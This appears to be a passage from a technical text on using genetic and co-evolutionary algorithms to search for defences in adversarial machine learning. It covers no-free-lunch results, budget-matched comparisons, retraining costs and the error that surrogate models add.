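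Suppose that a defence either stops an attack or fails, and that the defender wants one that stops all ten possible attacks. Once a defence has failed against one attack, there is no need to test it against the others. Averaged over all possible payoff tables, each result is like a coin toss, so an algorithm that drops a defence at its first failure needs about two tests per defence instead of ten. With 1,000 tests, it can examine about 500 defences and has a 39% chance of finding one that stops all ten attacks. An algorithm that always runs all ten tests can examine only 100 defences and has a 9% chance.

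This advantage comes from skipping useless tests, not from crossover or mutation, so a co-evolutionary algorithm that plays every defender against every attacker would not have it.

Wolpert and Macready also show that a search can guarantee a defence is better than the worst possible choice only if it tests every attack against that defence. With 100 defences and 1,000 attacks, a search could test 99,900 of the 100,000 pairs and still leave one attack untested for each defence, and that attack might be the worst one.

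The theorem still holds for the kind of co-evolution found in biology, where no champion faces a final opponent, as long as the process doesn't revisit earlier states. Service and Tauritz's *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution* classifies co-evolutionary algorithms by the type of solution they look for and gives another case in which some algorithms are better on average.

No practical method, including a genetic algorithm, guarantees a global solution to a large non-convex game, so researchers have to choose between methods by experiment.

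### Comparisons under equal budgets

Such experiments are not common enough. Dong and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks often measure safety and search effort separately, so it is hard to tell whether two methods needed the same effort for similar gains. They call for a benchmark that measures both under the same budget.

Some of the earlier experiments gave the competing methods equal resources, and evolutionary search did best on discrete problems. DARWIN's attacker beat the three rival methods in the earlier table at the same query limit. In the DefendIt game, the population-based algorithm started behind a simpler one but later overtook it, so stopping early would have led to the opposite conclusion.

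The evolved graph attack also beat the best gradient attack, but it used much more computation. In that comparison, the researchers equalised only the number of links each attack could change.

When a game is small enough for exact methods, they tend to do better than genetic algorithms. In the comparison on patrol schedules, the exact solver did better on average than the genetic algorithm with the same time limit, even though the solver had to fall back on a simple strategy in some games.

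On images, where small changes have small effects, the genetic attack needed only somewhat fewer queries than two methods that estimate gradients.

These experiments cover only a few problems, and most come from the developers of one of the methods. They suggest that a discrete choice whose parts interact is a much better reason to use a genetic algorithm than non-convexity. Even then, it must be practical to run thousands of evaluations.

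### The cost of retraining every candidate

Often they aren't cheap. Suppose that a defender evolves training settings for a classifier, with 100 candidates, 50 generations and 30 independent runs, and that each candidate takes 10 minutes to retrain. The total is

100 × 50 × 30 × 10 minutes = 1,500,000 minutes,

or 25,000 machine-hours. One machine would need almost three years. This doesn't include the time to attack each trained classifier, which may take longer than training it.

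Genetic algorithms are easy to run in parallel because the candidates in a generation don't depend on each other. With 3,000 machines, all 30 runs would finish in a little over eight hours, but they would still use 25,000 machine-hours. A single run would use only 833, but it wouldn't show how much the result depends on luck.

Evaluations that use less computation also help. Rathbun and colleagues found that about 150 attacked images per attack were enough to build a useful table for CIFAR-10, although they were unsure whether this would hold for data with more classes. For systems with many parts, Dong and colleagues suggest evolving only those that take few resources to test and strongly affect safety or performance.

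### Surrogate models and the error they add

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of the payoff. The program fits it to the candidates already evaluated, uses it to predict the payoffs of new ones, and runs the real evaluation only on the most promising.

In the example above, the program could evaluate all 100 candidates in the first generation and then only the 10 with the best predictions in each of the other 49 generations. Each run would then need 590 retrainings instead of 5,000, and the 30 runs would take 2,950 machine-hours, about 12% of the original time.

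The saving depends on the predictions being good enough. Let W(x) be the true payoff, s(x) the prediction, and ε the largest error anywhere, so that s(x) is always within ε of W(x). If the search picks the candidate x_s with the highest prediction, and x* is the true best, then

W(x_s) ≥ s(x_s) − ε ≥ s(x*) − ε ≥ W(x*) − 2ε.

The chosen defence can therefore be worse than the best one by up to twice the surrogate's largest error. If the surrogate predicts accuracy to within two percentage points, the chosen defence may be up to four points worse.

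In practice nobody knows ε, and the error can be very large in regions where the program has no data. In the spam game from earlier, suppose a program has evaluated shifts of 0, 1.652 and 3.25, for which the spammer's payoffs are 0.0122, 0.0217 and 0.0195. A parabola through these points peaks near a shift of 2.1 and predicts a payoff of about −0.04 at 7.5. The true payoff there is 0.17, the highest in the game, but a search guided by this surrogate would never try that shift. Spreading the first evaluations over the whole range would help, as would using some of the budget to evaluate candidates whose predictions are uncertain.

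Selection makes the surrogate's errors worse because it favours candidates that the surrogate scores too highly. This resembles the bias from noisy fitness scores, but re-evaluating a candidate with the same surrogate gives the same wrong score.

Surrogates also go out of date in co-evolution, because a defence's true score changes when the attackers change, and the surrogate will keep predicting the old score until the program retrains it on new results. If the original scores came from a weak attack search, the surrogate will learn to overrate the same defences that the search did.

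Before relying on the result, the defender should run the real evaluation on the ten best candidates from each of the 30 runs. Retraining them takes only 50 machine-hours. This corrects their scores but cannot recover a better candidate that the surrogate rejected.
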